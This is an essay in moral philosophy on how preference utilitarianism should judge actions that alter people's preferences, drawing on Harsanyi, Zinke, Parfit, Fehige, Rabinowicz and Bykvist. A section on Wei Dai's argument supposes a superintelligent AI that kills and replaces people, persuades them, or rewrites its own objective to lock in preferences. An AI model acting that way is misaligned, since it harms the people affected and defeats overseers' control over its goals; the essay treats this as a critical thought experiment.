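# Utilitarian Evaluation When Preferences Have Been Altered

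## Preferences, utility functions and what it means to alter them

Preference utilitarianism is the view that the best outcome is the one with the greatest total satisfaction of the preferences of those affected. It grew out of classical utilitarianism, which counts happiness. As Singer explains in *Practical Ethics*, classical utilitarians consider an action right if it produces more net happiness for everyone affected than any alternative would. In preference utilitarianism, a preference is satisfied when what the person wants comes about, even if the person feels no satisfaction.

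The economist John Harsanyi made much of the case for the switch. In *Utilities, Preferences, and Substantive Goods*, he argues that people want things outside their own heads, such as money, success and the love of other people. They want to actually have these things, and a perfect illusion of having them would not be enough. Parents who make sacrifices for a child mainly want the child to be happy, and their own pleasure is secondary. An older essay of his, reprinted in Sen and Williams's *Utilitarianism and beyond* (1982), rests on a principle he calls preference autonomy: in deciding what is good or bad for someone, "the ultimate criterion can only be his own wants and his own preferences."

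The principle gives no guidance on which preferences to use when a person's preferences change. Some actions change them, and someone judging such an action can appeal to what the person wanted before it or to what she wants after it, since both are her own preferences. Harsanyi was aware of this difficulty and proposed measuring a person's utility by her present preferences alone. But this doesn't settle which set to use, because her present preferences before the action differ from her present preferences after it.

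### Wanting a thing for its own sake

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Preferences* (2006) treats a preference as an agent's evaluation of one thing compared with another. Many economists have instead defined preference by choice, so that preferring tea to coffee just means picking tea when both are on offer. That definition is poorly suited to studying changed preferences, because choices depend on beliefs as well as wants. An emigrant who stops looking up fares home may no longer want to go, or may have heard that the route has closed. People also have preferences about things they cannot choose, such as which lottery number comes up. Preferences are better understood as states of mind, for which choices are good but imperfect evidence.

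Some preferences depend on others. A shopper prefers fluoride toothpaste because she wants sound teeth and believes that fluoride prevents cavities. If she lost that belief, she would lose the preference too. Philosophers call such a preference instrumental, or extrinsic. An intrinsic preference is one she holds for the thing itself. If someone keeps asking her why she wants something, she tends to reach an intrinsic preference when she runs out of reasons. A preference can also be both intrinsic and instrumental. For example, a citizen may value democracy for its own sake and also because he thinks it curbs corruption.

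*Well-Being and Changing Preferences*, by the philosopher Krister Bykvist, develops a theory of welfare that counts only intrinsic wants. If a person wants toothpaste only because she wants healthy teeth, counting both wants would count one concern twice. Bykvist also distinguishes two places where the value might lie: in the thing a person wants, or in the combination of her wanting it and its coming about. The difference is easy to overlook while wants stay the same. It matters once an action can produce new wants along with their objects, because we then need to know whether an additional satisfied want is good in itself.

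### Measuring strength by gambles

To add up satisfaction, a utilitarian needs to know how strongly people prefer things, which a ranking does not show. Any numbers can represent a ranking as long as preferred items get higher numbers. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Decision Theory* (2015) illustrates the problem with two pairs of outcomes, one numbered 2 and 4, the other 0 and 5. The first pair seems better because it averages 3 and the second averages 2.5. But if the numbers record only order, the 5 could just as well be a 10, and the second pair would then seem better, with an average of 5.

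Frank Ramsey in 1926, and later John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern, found a way to pin the numbers down by asking about gambles. Suppose someone likes Cardiff best as a holiday, then Bangkok, then Amsterdam. Offer her either Bangkok for certain or a lottery that sends her to Cardiff with probability p and to Amsterdam otherwise. When p is close to 1 she takes the lottery, and when it is close to 0 she takes Bangkok. Somewhere between, she does not mind which she gets. Say this happens at p = 3/4. Give Amsterdam the number 0 and Cardiff the number 1, and Bangkok must get the lottery's average:

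u(Bangkok) = 1/4 × 0 + 3/4 × 1 = 3/4.

If she had been indifferent at p = 1/20, Bangkok would have scored 1/20, barely better than Amsterdam. The assignment of numbers, u, is her utility function. It is cardinal because it represents how far apart the outcomes are as well as their order.

The 0 and the 1 were arbitrary. If we instead assign 1 to Amsterdam and 5 to Cardiff, Bangkok gets 4. Each new number is four times the old one plus one, and the new list represents the same preferences equally well. In general, if u represents someone's preferences, so does a × u + b for any positive a and any b. This change is called a positive affine transformation, and converting Celsius to Fahrenheit is an example. It preserves the ratios between gaps, but not the absolute size of the numbers. On both lists, the step from Amsterdam to Bangkok is three times the step from Bangkok to Cardiff. We also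 can't tell from people's choices between gambles whether Cardiff is worth as much to one person as to another. Two travellers could give the same answers about every lottery even if the three cities range from terrible to wonderful for one and from bad to slightly less bad for the other.

The procedure works only for people whose preferences hang together. Von Neumann and Morgenstern proved that a function of this kind exists just when four conditions hold:

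- Completeness: the person can rank any two options.
- Transitivity: if she ranks Cardiff at least as high as Bangkok and Bangkok at least as high as Amsterdam, she ranks Cardiff at least as high as Amsterdam.
- Continuity: for any outcome ranked between a better and a worse one, some lottery over those two is exactly as good to her.
- Independence: when two lotteries share a component, that component makes no difference to which she prefers.

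People break the last of these quite often. In a well-known case from the economist Maurice Allais, many people prefer a certain $2,400 to a lottery with a 33 per cent chance of $2,500, a 66 per cent chance of $2,400 and a 1 per cent chance of nothing, but also prefer a 33 per cent chance of $2,500 to a 34 per cent chance of $2,400. The second choice is the first with a 66 per cent chance of $2,400 removed from both options, so no utility function fits both answers. A utility function can at best approximate these people's preferences.

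Critics, including John Rawls, also objected that utilities inferred from gambles measure a taste for gambling, which has no moral weight. In the essay that Sen and Williams reprinted, Harsanyi replied with the example of a man who pays $5 for a one-in-a-thousand chance of $1,000. Although the prize is only 200 times the stake, buying the ticket implies that winning matters to him at least a thousand times as much as losing $5, perhaps because he badly needs a deposit on a car. On this view, the risks people accept are evidence of how much they care about the outcome, and someone who risked his life to get a university education has shown that he cares about it a great deal. The reply is persuasive when the person has a reason like this for wanting the prize. It is weaker for a man who simply enjoys the draw, since his enjoyment would be counted as a need for the money.

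These functions let Harsanyi write the utilitarian standard as a formula. Someone who had to choose a society without knowing who she would be in it, and who gave herself an equal chance of being each of its n members, would maximise the average of everyone's utilities, (U₁ + U₂ + … + Uₙ)/n. For a fixed population, the average ranks outcomes in the same order as the total. Each U represents one member's preferences, which the formula takes as given.

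### What counts as altering a preference

A person's preferences have been altered if some event or action has made their intrinsic preferences differ from those they had before or would otherwise have had. The definition includes "would otherwise have had" mainly to cover children. A child brought up to love the sea may never have preferred the hills, but she might have come to prefer them in another family.

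Many changes that look like alterations of preference are something else, most commonly learning. Harsanyi describes Ron, who has pneumonia and asks for medicine B because he wrongly believes that it works better than A. If he learns the truth, he will ask for A. He still wants to get well, and only his belief about how to do it has changed. But information can also alter preferences. A sociable man who learns that someone he loved has died may lose his taste for company altogether. Unlike Ron's new request, his indifference to company does not follow from the news together with what he wanted before.

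Choices can also change because circumstances do, even when tastes stay fixed. Someone who wants ice cream in July and soup in January has one set of preferences, which takes the weather into account. In 1977 the economists George Stigler and Gary Becker took this idea much further, arguing that addiction, habit, fashion and the effects of advertising can be explained without any change of taste. In their model, the heroin user has always wanted euphoria, but after past use more heroin is needed to produce it. The follower of fashion has always wanted to stand out, but the styles that achieve this keep changing.

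This ingenious account does not eliminate real changes in preference. A theorist can nearly always explain a change in behaviour by positing a deeper, constant want, but that want may be no better supported than the change it replaces. Heroin acts on the brain, so it would be odd if it left the user's wants unaltered. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on preferences adds that appetites shift with blood sugar, hormones and age, and that self-restraint makes little sense unless people can foresee changes in their own motives and guard against them.

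A change can be so large that it is doubtful whether the same person remains. Parfit (1973), in *Later selves and moral principles*, held that a person's identity over time consists in psychological and physical continuity, with no further fact behind it. Psychological connections can be stronger or weaker, so there need be no precise point at which alteration ends and replacement begins. Parfit concluded that a later self with few ties to an earlier one may be less bound by the earlier self's promises and less deserving of punishment for its crimes. If a treatment had wiped out someone's memories, character and attachments together, judging it would mean weighing the loss of one person against the arrival of another, which is a different problem. A change to one strong preference that leaves nearly everything else intact is an alteration on any reasonable view.

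### Chosen, natural and imposed changes

Some people try to change what they want. A smoker who would rather not want cigarettes may go to a clinic, or stop seeing the friends he smokes with. Elijah Millgram has questioned whether such efforts can produce real desires. He imagines a car salesman who, for his job, makes himself like the useless accessories he sells. After the salesman loses his job, the dealer offers him a car with all of them fitted, but he remembers how he acquired the taste and does not act on it. The story is good evidence that making oneself like something on command does not produce a real desire. It is weaker evidence against slower methods, since someone who has learned to enjoy opera by going to it can remember the dull early evenings and still enjoy it.

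Most preference change is unplanned. Bricker observes in *Prudence* that our values keep shifting throughout life, so a person's idea of the good at one time may conflict sharply with her idea of it at another. Strohmaier and Messerli begin *Preference Change* with a child who wanted to be a firefighter and has become an adult who prefers tax accountancy. Part of this change comes from learning that people scarcely notice. Harsanyi writes that satisfying behaviour gets reinforced, and that the effect can spread to things that merely resemble the original, so that a man comes to dislike a stranger whose accent reminds him of a bad teacher.

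Other changes are caused by someone else, such as a parent, an advertiser or a doctor. The categories often mix, because a person chooses an act and the change of preference comes with it. *Prudence for Changing Selves* (Bykvist 2006) discusses someone thinking about marriage who knows that he will prefer to be single if he marries, and prefer to be married if he stays single. The definition of preference utilitarianism does not refer to where a preference came from, and philosophers disagree about whether it should.

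### A woman and two lives

A woman lives far from the city where she grew up and wants to go back. She wants this intrinsically, not for cheaper rent or a better job, and no news about either would change her mind. In life A, her family moves her home and her preferences stay the same. In life B, she stays where she is, and a treatment makes her want to stay. She keeps her memories, her friends and the rest of her character, so she is still the same person.

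In *A Case for Preference-Directed Utilitarianism*, Alexandra Zinke distinguishes between satisfying preferences by changing the facts they are about, as in life A, and satisfying them by changing the preferences to fit the facts, as in life B. (Preferences are also facts about the world, as Zinke concedes, so the labels are a little rough.)

Write u_old for the utility function that represents her preferences before any treatment, and u_new for the one that represents her preferences after it. Each function scores both lives:

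| | Life A: home, preferences unchanged | Life B: away, preferences altered |
|---|---|---|
| u_old | 6 | 1 |
| u_new | 2 | 9 |

The scores apply to whole lives, including what she wants while living them. The 1 that u_old assigns to life B is the score for a life in which she stays away and is glad to. This rules out a reading in the style of Stigler and Becker, in which she had always wanted to live wherever she would feel at home and the treatment only changed where that was. If she had always wanted that, she would have given life B a high score from the start.

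Her preferences among gambles that include other lives as prizes fix the spacing within each row. Before the treatment, for instance, she would be indifferent between a third life scored at 3.5 and an even chance of A or B. Comparing a 6 in the upper row with a 9 in the lower one requires the further assumption that the rows are comparable, which still has to be examined.

The order within each row does not depend on it. Life A is better than life B by the preferences she had before the treatment (6 to 1), but worse by the preferences the treatment gives her (2 to 9).

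## Why maximising satisfied preferences can favour changing people

The woman would be satisfied if her family moved her home or if a doctor made her want to stay where she is. *The Preference Utilitarian's Time Inconsistency Problem*, by Wei Dai, quotes a member of an online forum for utilitarians who asked in May 2007: if the aim is for the world to match what people want, "wouldn't it be much easier to change peoples' preferences than the universe?"

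### What a plain sum rewards

Whether maximising satisfied preferences favours changing people depends on how we add up satisfaction. In *Preferentism and the Paradox of Desire*, Skow uses a simple method to score someone's welfare at a moment, adding the strengths of her satisfied desires and subtracting the strengths of her frustrated ones. Someone with a satisfied desire of strength 10 and frustrated desires with a total strength of 6 scores 10 − 6 = 4.

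Suppose the woman's wish to go home has strength s. While she is away, it contributes −s to the total. If her family moves her home, it contributes +s, a gain of 2s. If the doctor merely erases the wish, the −s disappears and the gain is only s, so the move is better. But the doctor can also replace the wish with a new one, to stay where she is. If the new wish has strength t, the gain is s + t. The treatment then does as well as the move when t equals s, and better when t is larger. The total depends only on how strong her wishes are and whether they are satisfied, so it does not distinguish between moving her and changing what she wants.

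The whole-life scores give the same result. If we score each life by the preferences she has while living it, life A gets 6 and life B gets 9, so the treatment is better if the two numbers are on the same scale. Even if the new wish were no stronger than the old one, the treatment could still be better because it is cheaper. If the move costs £20,000 and the treatment costs £200, a utilitarian who chooses the treatment has £19,800 more to spend on other people's preferences. So if such treatments were cheap and reliable, someone who maximised the plain sum would use them often.

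### The pop star and the honeymoon

Zinke, in *Two Ways to Satisfy (and No Way to Satisfy Utilitarians)*, separates three versions of preference utilitarianism. According to radical world-directed utilitarianism, an action is good if and only if it maximises the satisfaction of the preferences people already have, so only changes in the facts count. According to radical preference-directed utilitarianism, only changing preferences to fit the facts counts. According to liberal preference utilitarianism, both count. Zinke quickly rejects the preference-directed version because, if Ben is starving and we have food, it would count only making him want to die as good, when feeding him is clearly good too. She defends the liberal version over the world-directed one.

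Zinke begins with Ann, a teenager who longs to be a pop star but sings terribly. Lessons won't help, so if her parents want her preferences to be satisfied, they have to change this one, perhaps by encouraging her painting or introducing her to punk. Years later, Ann is planning her honeymoon with Ben. She wants the mountains, he wants the sea, they can't afford both, and they are determined to go together. Both can be satisfied only if at least one of them comes to want something else. Zinke concludes that it is sometimes right to satisfy preferences by changing them, which the world-directed version rules out.

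Both examples are persuasive, though partly for reasons unrelated to the total. Ann's parents use mild methods, which leave her free to go on singing, and they may spare her years of disappointment. If they slipped her a pill that overnight replaced her desire to sing with a desire to paint, the total could rise just as much, but many people would object. On the honeymoon, Ann and Ben presumably also want to please each other, so whoever gives way may be acting on a preference they already have.

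Zinke also argues, without relying on the examples, that the idea that satisfied preferences are good is immediately appealing. The world-directed utilitarian needs a more complicated idea, that satisfying preferences is good only if the preferences already exist, and must justify that restriction.

### The preference adjustment machine

The liberal version also has an uncomfortable consequence, which Zinke illustrates with an imaginary machine. The machine deletes every preference that the facts do not satisfy, then creates the strongest possible preferences for whatever is the case. If the number of fish in the Amazon is even, Ann comes to want this intensely. Once everyone is connected, everyone wants the world exactly as it is, and total satisfaction is as high as it can be for the existing population. Liberal preference utilitarianism therefore obliges us to plug in ourselves and everyone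 else. Zinke finds this hard to accept, though she allows that some readers won't mind, and she considers them liberal preference utilitarians.

Zinke thinks the view is no more attractive if the machine can only alter the content of existing preferences and not add new ones, and she seems to be right. The machine could still make a father who longed for his daughter's recovery long just as strongly for her illness to continue, since he would have the same number of preferences as before. Excluding trivial preferences does not help much either. It would rule out the cases of the fish and the dinosaur, but the machine could still make prisoners love their prison, because where one lives is not trivial.

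### Parfit's drug

Derek Parfit described a milder case in *Reasons and Persons* (1984), which Zinke cites alongside her own. Someone offers to make your life go better by injecting you with an addictive drug. You will then wake each morning with an extremely strong desire for another injection, which you can satisfy at once because he will give you all the supplies you need. The injections are neither pleasant nor painful, and the rest of your life is unchanged.

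Most people would refuse the offer. Parfit supposes that you would regret the addiction afterwards, but less strongly than you would crave the drug. If the craving has strength 10 and the regret has strength 3, each day adds 7 to the plain sum, so by that measure the offer improves your life.

Parfit blamed this result on adding up the satisfaction of separate desires. He called theories that do this summative, and contrasted them with global theories, which count only a person's preferences about her life as a whole, or about large parts of it considered as wholes. You prefer the whole life without the drug to the whole life with it, so on a global theory the injection makes your life worse, however many cravings you then satisfy. Any desire theory of well-being has to choose between adding and judging as a whole. Hemmerich (2023), in *Trivially Satisfied Desires*, argues that such theories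 need a principle of aggregation, and reconstructs four candidates.

A global theory gives the right answer about the drug because the addict still prefers a life without it. The injection gives him a new desire every morning but doesn't change which life he prefers. The woman's treatment, however, changes her preference between whole lives. The scores in her table were already for whole lives, and after the treatment she prefers life B to life A. A global theorist still has to decide which of her two whole-life preferences counts.

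### Preferences against being changed

Many people would rather nobody changed what they want. Ann may want to be a pop star and also want no one to talk her out of it. Zinke very strongly prefers that no neuroscientist remove her preference not to commit suicide. If these higher-order preferences count, changing someone's preferences will usually frustrate strong ones, and total preference satisfaction may fall.

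Zinke replies that this only shows that the changes have to be made in the right order. Ann's parents should start with her wish to be left alone. Once that is gone, she no longer minds if they change her ambition too. If a further wish protects her wish to be left alone, they must start with that one, and if every wish is protected by another, they must change them all at once. Zinke finds one possible exception, a preference that refers to itself, such as the wish that nobody interfere with this very wish. No one can remove it without frustrating it, but satisfying all her other preferences may outweigh that loss.

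The reply requires Zinke to assume that a preference stops counting once the person has lost it. Suppose that on Monday Ann wants nobody ever to change her ambition. On Tuesday her parents remove this wish, and on Wednesday they change the ambition. If lost preferences still count, her parents have frustrated her Monday preference.

Some preference utilitarians would still count a preference that nobody holds any longer. Tomasik (2006), in *Hedonistic vs. Preference Utilitarianism*, discusses a grandfather whose dying wish is to leave his fortune to his favourite grandson. Tomasik leans towards counting the wish after the grandfather has died, but is not certain.

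Counting lost preferences would still not give people a veto over being changed. In a plain sum, Ann's Monday wish to be left as she is would count according to its strength, like any other preference, so a treatment that produced enough satisfaction afterwards would outweigh it.

### Putting existing preferences first

Zinke concludes from the machine case that the liberal version is incomplete. She sketches a rule she calls the Preference Principle to illustrate what is missing. Under this rule, we should first satisfy people's actual preferences, so long as these are intrinsic and would survive informed reflection, and change preferences only when we cannot satisfy them. The rule allows Ann's parents to interest her in painting and does not require anyone to enter the machine.

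The rule lets us change someone whenever it is impossible to satisfy everyone, and people's preferences conflict all the time. Two candidates want the same job, and three neighbours want three different things done with one field. Zinke herself says that a desire to torture a cat can be described as a conflict between the torturer's preferences and the cat's. The rule also gives the woman little protection, because if her family cannot raise the money to move her, her preference is impossible to satisfy and the rule recommends the treatment.

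More fundamentally, Zinke doubts whether a preference utilitarian can justify any such rule. The natural reasons for it are that people should shape their own preferences, or that changing them threatens a person's autonomy or identity. But on her definition of preference utilitarianism, only the satisfaction of preferences is good, and none of these reasons concerns how much satisfaction there is.

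A preference utilitarian can offer practical reasons for caution. Treatments go wrong, the people in charge of them may act in their own interests, and a population that expects to be treated will be anxious. These are good reasons at present, but they would no longer apply if a treatment were safe, cheap and secret. They can therefore support a rule of thumb, but not the Preference Principle, which is supposed to hold even for a perfect machine.

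Zinke is right about preference utilitarianism as she defines it. But preferences might matter in another way. Perhaps we have a reason to satisfy a preference that already exists, but no such reason to create a new one. This would justify treating existing preferences differently on the basis of preferences alone, without appealing to autonomy.

### Fehige's antifrustrationism

In *A Pareto Principle for Possible People* (1998), Christoph Fehige defends a doctrine he calls antifrustrationism. It holds that, other things being equal, having a satisfied preference is as good as not having the preference at all. In his best-known example, we paint the tree nearest to the Sydney Opera House red and give Kate a pill that makes her want that tree to be red. Kate now has an extra satisfied preference, but it is hard to believe that we have done her any good.

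On this view Parfit's drug is no benefit. The satisfied cravings count for nothing, and the regret counts against it. There is also no point in making Ann care about fish. The view differs from the plain sum as follows, for a single preference of strength s:

| Change | Plain sum | Antifrustrationism |
|---|---|---|
| Satisfy a frustrated preference by changing the facts | +2s | +s |
| Delete a frustrated preference | +s | +s |
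| Create a preference that the facts already satisfy | +s | 0 |
| Delete a satisfied preference | −s | 0 |

Antifrustrationism removes the reward for creating preferences but keeps the reward for deleting frustrated ones. It is worse than the plain sum in one respect, because it makes erasing a wish worth as much as granting it, whereas under the plain sum granting it is worth twice as much. If the doctor can erase the woman's wish to go home for £200, antifrustrationism gives her family no reason to pay more than that to move her home. A machine that erased every frustrated preference and created none would score perfectly, even if it left people wanting almost nothing.

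An antifrustrationist can soften this by counting preferences that people have lost. If the woman once wanted to spend her later years at home, and she spends them elsewhere, that wish remains frustrated. The treatment only prevents further frustrated wishes of that kind. Fehige's view also needs something like this to deal with death. The Center for Reducing Suffering points out that antifrustrationism can count someone as worse off for dying prematurely, because a preference can be frustrated without the person experiencing anything. But if a person's wish to live stopped counting when they died, killing them painlessly would remove all their frustrations and add none.

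### The object of a preference and its satisfaction

The plain sum and antifrustrationism both attach value, good or bad, to the relation between a preference and the facts. In *Value Based on Preferences* (1996), Wlodek Rabinowicz and Jan Österberg debate whether preference utilitarians should do this. Österberg defends the satisfaction reading, on which it is good in itself that people's preferences are satisfied. Rabinowicz defends the object reading, on which the things people prefer are themselves good. If people want a rainforest to survive for its own sake, Österberg would say the good thing is that they get what they want, while Rabinowicz would say it is the forest's survival.

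Rabinowicz (1996) argues in *Värde grundat på preferens*, a shorter Swedish paper on the same dispute, that the object reading fits our motives better. Someone who wants to understand the theory of relativity out of curiosity aims to understand it, not to understand it on condition that he still wants to. He may not care at all about having satisfied desires as such. Rabinowicz also finds it hard to see why getting what they want should be good for people if the things they want are never good. A theory that combines these claims depends on people continuing to value things that are worthless according to the theory.

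The two readings lead to different evaluations when preferences change. Critics often object that, according to preference utilitarianism, the rainforest would lose its value if we stopped caring about it. Rabinowicz thinks this holds only on the satisfaction reading, on which we judge an imagined situation by the preferences people would have in it. On his own reading, we judge it by the preferences we actually have about it. If we want the forest to survive even in a world where nobody would care, then its survival would be good there too. Nothing would be gained by making everyone indifferent to trees and then felling them. Rabinowicz borrows Bykvist's analogy of an umbrella one metre long, which would still be one metre long in a world where people had adopted a longer standard metre.

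Moving the value from the satisfaction to the object does not by itself remove the incentive to change people. Van Weelden (2018), in *On Two Interpretations of the Desire-Satisfaction Theory of Prudential Value*, compares the same two readings as theories of what is good for a person, and points out that they can agree exactly on how well off everyone is. If Ronnie wants to dance and does, his well-being rises by the same amount whether the good thing is the dancing or the combination of dancing and wanting to. Likewise, if we made Ronnie want to sit at home, sitting at home would become good for him on either reading. The incentive disappears only because Rabinowicz adds that actual preferences settle what is good in every situation, including those where people would want something else.

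This addition is hard to defend. Rabinowicz compares it to the way we care about real suffering but not about the horrors of merely possible worlds, and admits that the importance of the line between real and unreal may be a brute fact. The comparison also fits a real change of preference badly. If the woman has the treatment, her new preferences will be as real as her old ones, so her actual preferences will include both sets, and one still has to choose between them or combine them. One can choose the set she has now and hold it fixed, but that is a further decision that doesn't follow from her being actual.

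Several philosophers have doubted that the object reading is utilitarian. McNaughton and Garrard (1996) observe that it could count a world as valuable even if nobody in it had any preferences, since our preferences about that world would be enough. Utilitarians normally value things because they improve someone's life, but here no one's life need be involved. Van Roojen (1996) adds that the reading can recommend plainly anti-utilitarian choices, depending on what people actually want. He suggests dropping the restriction to actual preferences. A benevolent person would want for other people whatever those people would want if they were different, because those things would then make up their good. This restores the link with welfare, but the standard again changes with people's preferences.

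Rabinowicz therefore offers a preference-based reason for not treating new preferences as a gain, which Zinke doubted could be found. But he can do so only by loosening the link between what is good and what is good for someone. Zinke's doubt still applies to preference utilitarians who keep that link.

### Hedonism and objective lists

Other utilitarians avoid the shifting standard by judging lives by something other than preferences. A hedonist would compare how happy the woman would be in life A and in life B. The treatment changes what she wants and may make her happier, but it does not change what happiness is.

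Hedonists can favour changing people even though their standard is fixed. If the treatment would make the woman happier than the move, they would favour it, in principle even if she objected both before and afterwards. Tomasik mentions the fear that people would be dragged into pleasure chambers against their will, and thinks the preference view captures individual autonomy better.

Hedonists also have to disregard many things that people want. A monk may choose to fast for two weeks for a higher calling, and a grumpy man may prefer to stay grumpy. Hedonists can respect such choices only if this increases overall happiness. Some philosophers accept this implication. Singer, for many years a prominent preference utilitarian, has moved to a view close to the hedonism of the Victorian philosopher Henry Sidgwick, because he came to believe that only conscious experiences matter.

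Happiness may also be less independent of preferences than hedonists need it to be. People with pain asymbolia feel pain without finding it unpleasant. Tomasik does not think such pain is very bad, and infers that wanting pain to stop is an important part of what makes it bad. Van Weelden notes that some philosophers think an experience is a pleasure partly because the person desires it. If they are right, a treatment that changed which experiences someone desired would change which of them were pleasures, and the hedonist's standard would change too.

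Objective-list theorists hold that certain things are good for people whether or not they want them. The list might include knowledge, friendship and close family ties. If family ties are on it, and life A has more of them, life A keeps all of that advantage even when the treatment makes the woman stop caring about them. A drawback is that the theory may count things as good for people who care nothing about them. Van Weelden illustrates this worry with Ronnie again, this time supposing that he does not care about dancing at all and could not be brought to care. Many philosophers think that dancing is then too remote from Ronnie to be good for him at all.

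Some objective-list theorists have tried to answer this worry by adding desire satisfaction to the list. Guy Fletcher instead argues that the best list would contain only goods that involve a favourable attitude from the person who has them. Either change makes the theory more plausible in Ronnie's case, but altering someone's attitudes can then once again raise her score.

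## Judging every outcome by one fixed set of preferences

Under the fixed-standard rule, a preference utilitarian scores every outcome by one set of preferences, including outcomes in which people would no longer have those preferences. This removes the reward for changing people's preferences. The usual choice is the set people hold before the change. For the woman who wants to go home, that means scoring both lives by u_old. Life A gets 6 and life B gets 1, so her family should move her.

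This result doesn't depend on how well the treatment works. A stronger treatment might raise life B's score under u_new from 9 to 900, but the rule doesn't use u_new, so life B still gets 1. We also don't have to compare the two rows of her table. But fixing u_new instead would favour life B, so anyone who adopts the rule has to say which preferences to fix and why.

A fixed set of preferences can still take account of what people will want later. In *Choosing for Changing Selves*, Pettigrew (2018) recalls telling his brother, who loathed broccoli, that he might learn to like it. His brother asked why he would want to, since he would then eat it. The reply is funny because the brother wants food he enjoys, which gives him a reason to learn to like broccoli. The woman's case is different because her low score for life B already takes into account that she would be glad to stay.

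### Wei Dai's three sums

For a whole population, the date at which we fix preferences matters even more, because people are born and die. Wei Dai's 2010 post *The Preference Utilitarian's Time Inconsistency Problem* compares three sums that someone might program a super-intelligent AI to maximise. The first, U, covers everyone who ever exists in a given history of the world. An AI maximising U might kill everyone now alive and create people who are easier to satisfy, or it might persuade us to be happier with the world as it is.

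The second sum, U′, covers only the people who exist when the AI makes its decision. The AI cannot raise U′ by replacing them, because the new people are not counted, or by persuading them, as long as U′ uses the preferences they have at that moment.

However, U′ changes when the population changes. Suppose Dilys and Owen are the only people alive today, Cara will be born tomorrow, and the AI will build either a library or a park next week.

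| | Dilys | Owen | Cara | Sum today | Sum next week |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Library | 3 | 2 | 0 | 5 | 5 |
| Park | 2 | 1 | 5 | 3 | 8 |

The library is better today, by 5 to 3, but the park will be better next week, by 8 to 5. The AI can foresee that it will build the park, which scores 2 less than the library on the sum it is maximising today. If it can alter its own program, it will replace U′ with a third sum, U″, which covers only the people alive at T0, the fixed date on which it makes the alteration.

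The AI is then consistent, but it locks in the preferences of whoever happened to be alive at T0. Wei Dai doubts that many utilitarians would want those preferences to shape the whole future of the universe.

### Replies to the argument

One reader replied that only a badly programmed AI would make the switch. U′ gives different sums at different times, while U″ always gives the same one, so "current utility function" could mean either. This is correct, and someone could build an AI that always serves whoever is alive at the moment and leaves that arrangement alone. But such an AI would not be trying to bring about the best history by any single ranking. If we gave it one by adding up, over all times, the satisfaction of the people alive at each time, the total would include people not yet born and preferences not yet formed. The AI would then have a reason to shape those people and preferences,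 as it did under U. A utilitarian who wants one ranking of histories seems to be left with either the incentive in U or the arbitrary date in U″.

Other readers accepted the arbitrary date because people alive now care about their own future selves and about future generations, so U″ already includes that concern. One of them thought that adding anything further would be as arbitrary as adding the preferences of a machine that wants paperclips. But U″ counts future people only as much as present people care about them, and would give them no weight if everyone alive at T0 were indifferent to later generations. Utilitarians normally think that a person's preferences matter whether or not anyone else cares.

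Another reader suggested that the AI take decisions one at a time, judging each by people's current preferences and ignoring its effects on those preferences. The AI would use a tribe's existing preferences to decide whether to industrialise it, and if it went ahead, it would use the tribe's new preferences to make later decisions. Critics objected that if the AI saved someone's life by freezing them, they would have no current preferences, so the AI could then ignore them. They also pointed out that nothing would stop the AI from rewriting itself to serve today's preferences for ever, which was the original problem. The reader conceded that the proposal did not work as he had hoped.

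The economist Robin Hanson, whose moral theory Wei Dai had mentioned as a possible solution, argued in the discussion against excluding any creatures, even merely possible ones. If we leave those out, he said, we may go on to leave out future creatures, then animals, and eventually everyone except our friends. But we can't give every possible preference equal weight, because for each possible utility function there is another that ranks everything the opposite way, and the two cancel out. Hanson gets his weights from an imagined deal, in which creatures count if they have something to offer or if someone who has something to offer cares about them. This avoids the cancelling, but chickens would count for very little, and one reader objected that it sounds more like "might is right" than utilitarianism.

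### Two meanings of "actual preferences"

Another proposal, which might seem less arbitrary, is to count people's actual preferences. *Well-Being and Changing Preferences* shows that this could mean two things. On one reading, people's actual preferences are the ones they have in whichever life comes about. Bykvist imagines a philosopher choosing between a post in Oxford and a life as a folk fiddler in Sweden. She will prefer whichever life she leads, so her actual preferences will make that life the better one. Likewise, whether the family of the woman far from home chooses the move or the treatment, their choice will turn out to have been better.

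This means the standard can't be used for choosing. The philosopher wants to know which life is best so that she can decide, but to find out, she would first have to know what she will decide. If she already believes she will go to Oxford, she has nothing left to deliberate about. Bykvist adds that, on this reading, a life can be better for someone even though it would not be better for her to lead it. This happens whenever she prefers that life to her own but would stop preferring it if she led it.

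We could instead require only that a choice be ratifiable, meaning at least as good as the alternatives by the preferences the person would have after making it. Bykvist replies that sometimes no option passes this test, as with the man who will wish he were single if he marries and wish he were married if he doesn't. In the woman's case both options pass, so the test doesn't help her family choose.

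On the other reading, "actual" always refers to our world, even when we are discussing lives that nobody leads. This gives a stable standard, but it leaves out some people's preferences. A child whom a couple could have conceived but didn't has no actual preferences, so we can't use them to judge which of two lives would have been better for her. The couple may have preferences about the child's life, but Bykvist holds that how well someone fares must depend on her own. The standard is also insensitive to how people would have changed. If the philosopher actually goes to Oxford and dislikes the fiddling life, that life would have been bad for her even if she would have loved living it. This reading therefore gives up one of the main attractions of preference theories, which is that they adapt to what each person is like.

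Rabinowicz relies on this reading when he lets our actual preferences settle what is good in every situation. In its defence, he argues that if we identified with merely possible people when judging possible cases, we would have to do so when judging the actual case too. But there are far too many possible people, and their conflicting preferences might cancel out. He also doesn't think we can judge each possible case by the preferences people have in it, because the rainforest would then be worthless wherever people were indifferent to it, and anything with intrinsic value must have it in every possible situation.

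These arguments work better for rainforests than for lives. It is odd to say that a forest loses its intrinsic value because people become indifferent to it, but not that fiddling would be good for the fiddler and bad for the philosopher, even if they are two possible versions of one person.

Rabinowicz also reports an objection from Sven Danielsson, who asked how value can depend on preferences if it would stay the same whatever people preferred. Rabinowicz answers by making value relative to a perspective. Certain things are valuable in every possible world relative to our preferences, and other things are valuable in every possible world relative to other preferences. For the woman, this only restates her table. Bykvist calls this kind of move a last resort, because we want to know which life is better for her, not just which is better relative to one attitude or another.

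Even if only our world counts, we still need a date, since the treatment would make both u_old and u_new part of it.

### The wish to be a poet

Parfit wrote that when he was young, he most wanted to be a poet. This wish did not depend on his still having it later. After he lost it, he asked whether it still gave him a reason to write poems. Richard Brandt, whom Pettigrew quotes, thought it would be strange for anyone to base a decision partly on what they wanted ten years ago. This is awkward for the fixed-standard rule, because if we had fixed Parfit's preferences when he was young, we would still have to say, decades after he lost interest, that his best life was a poet's.

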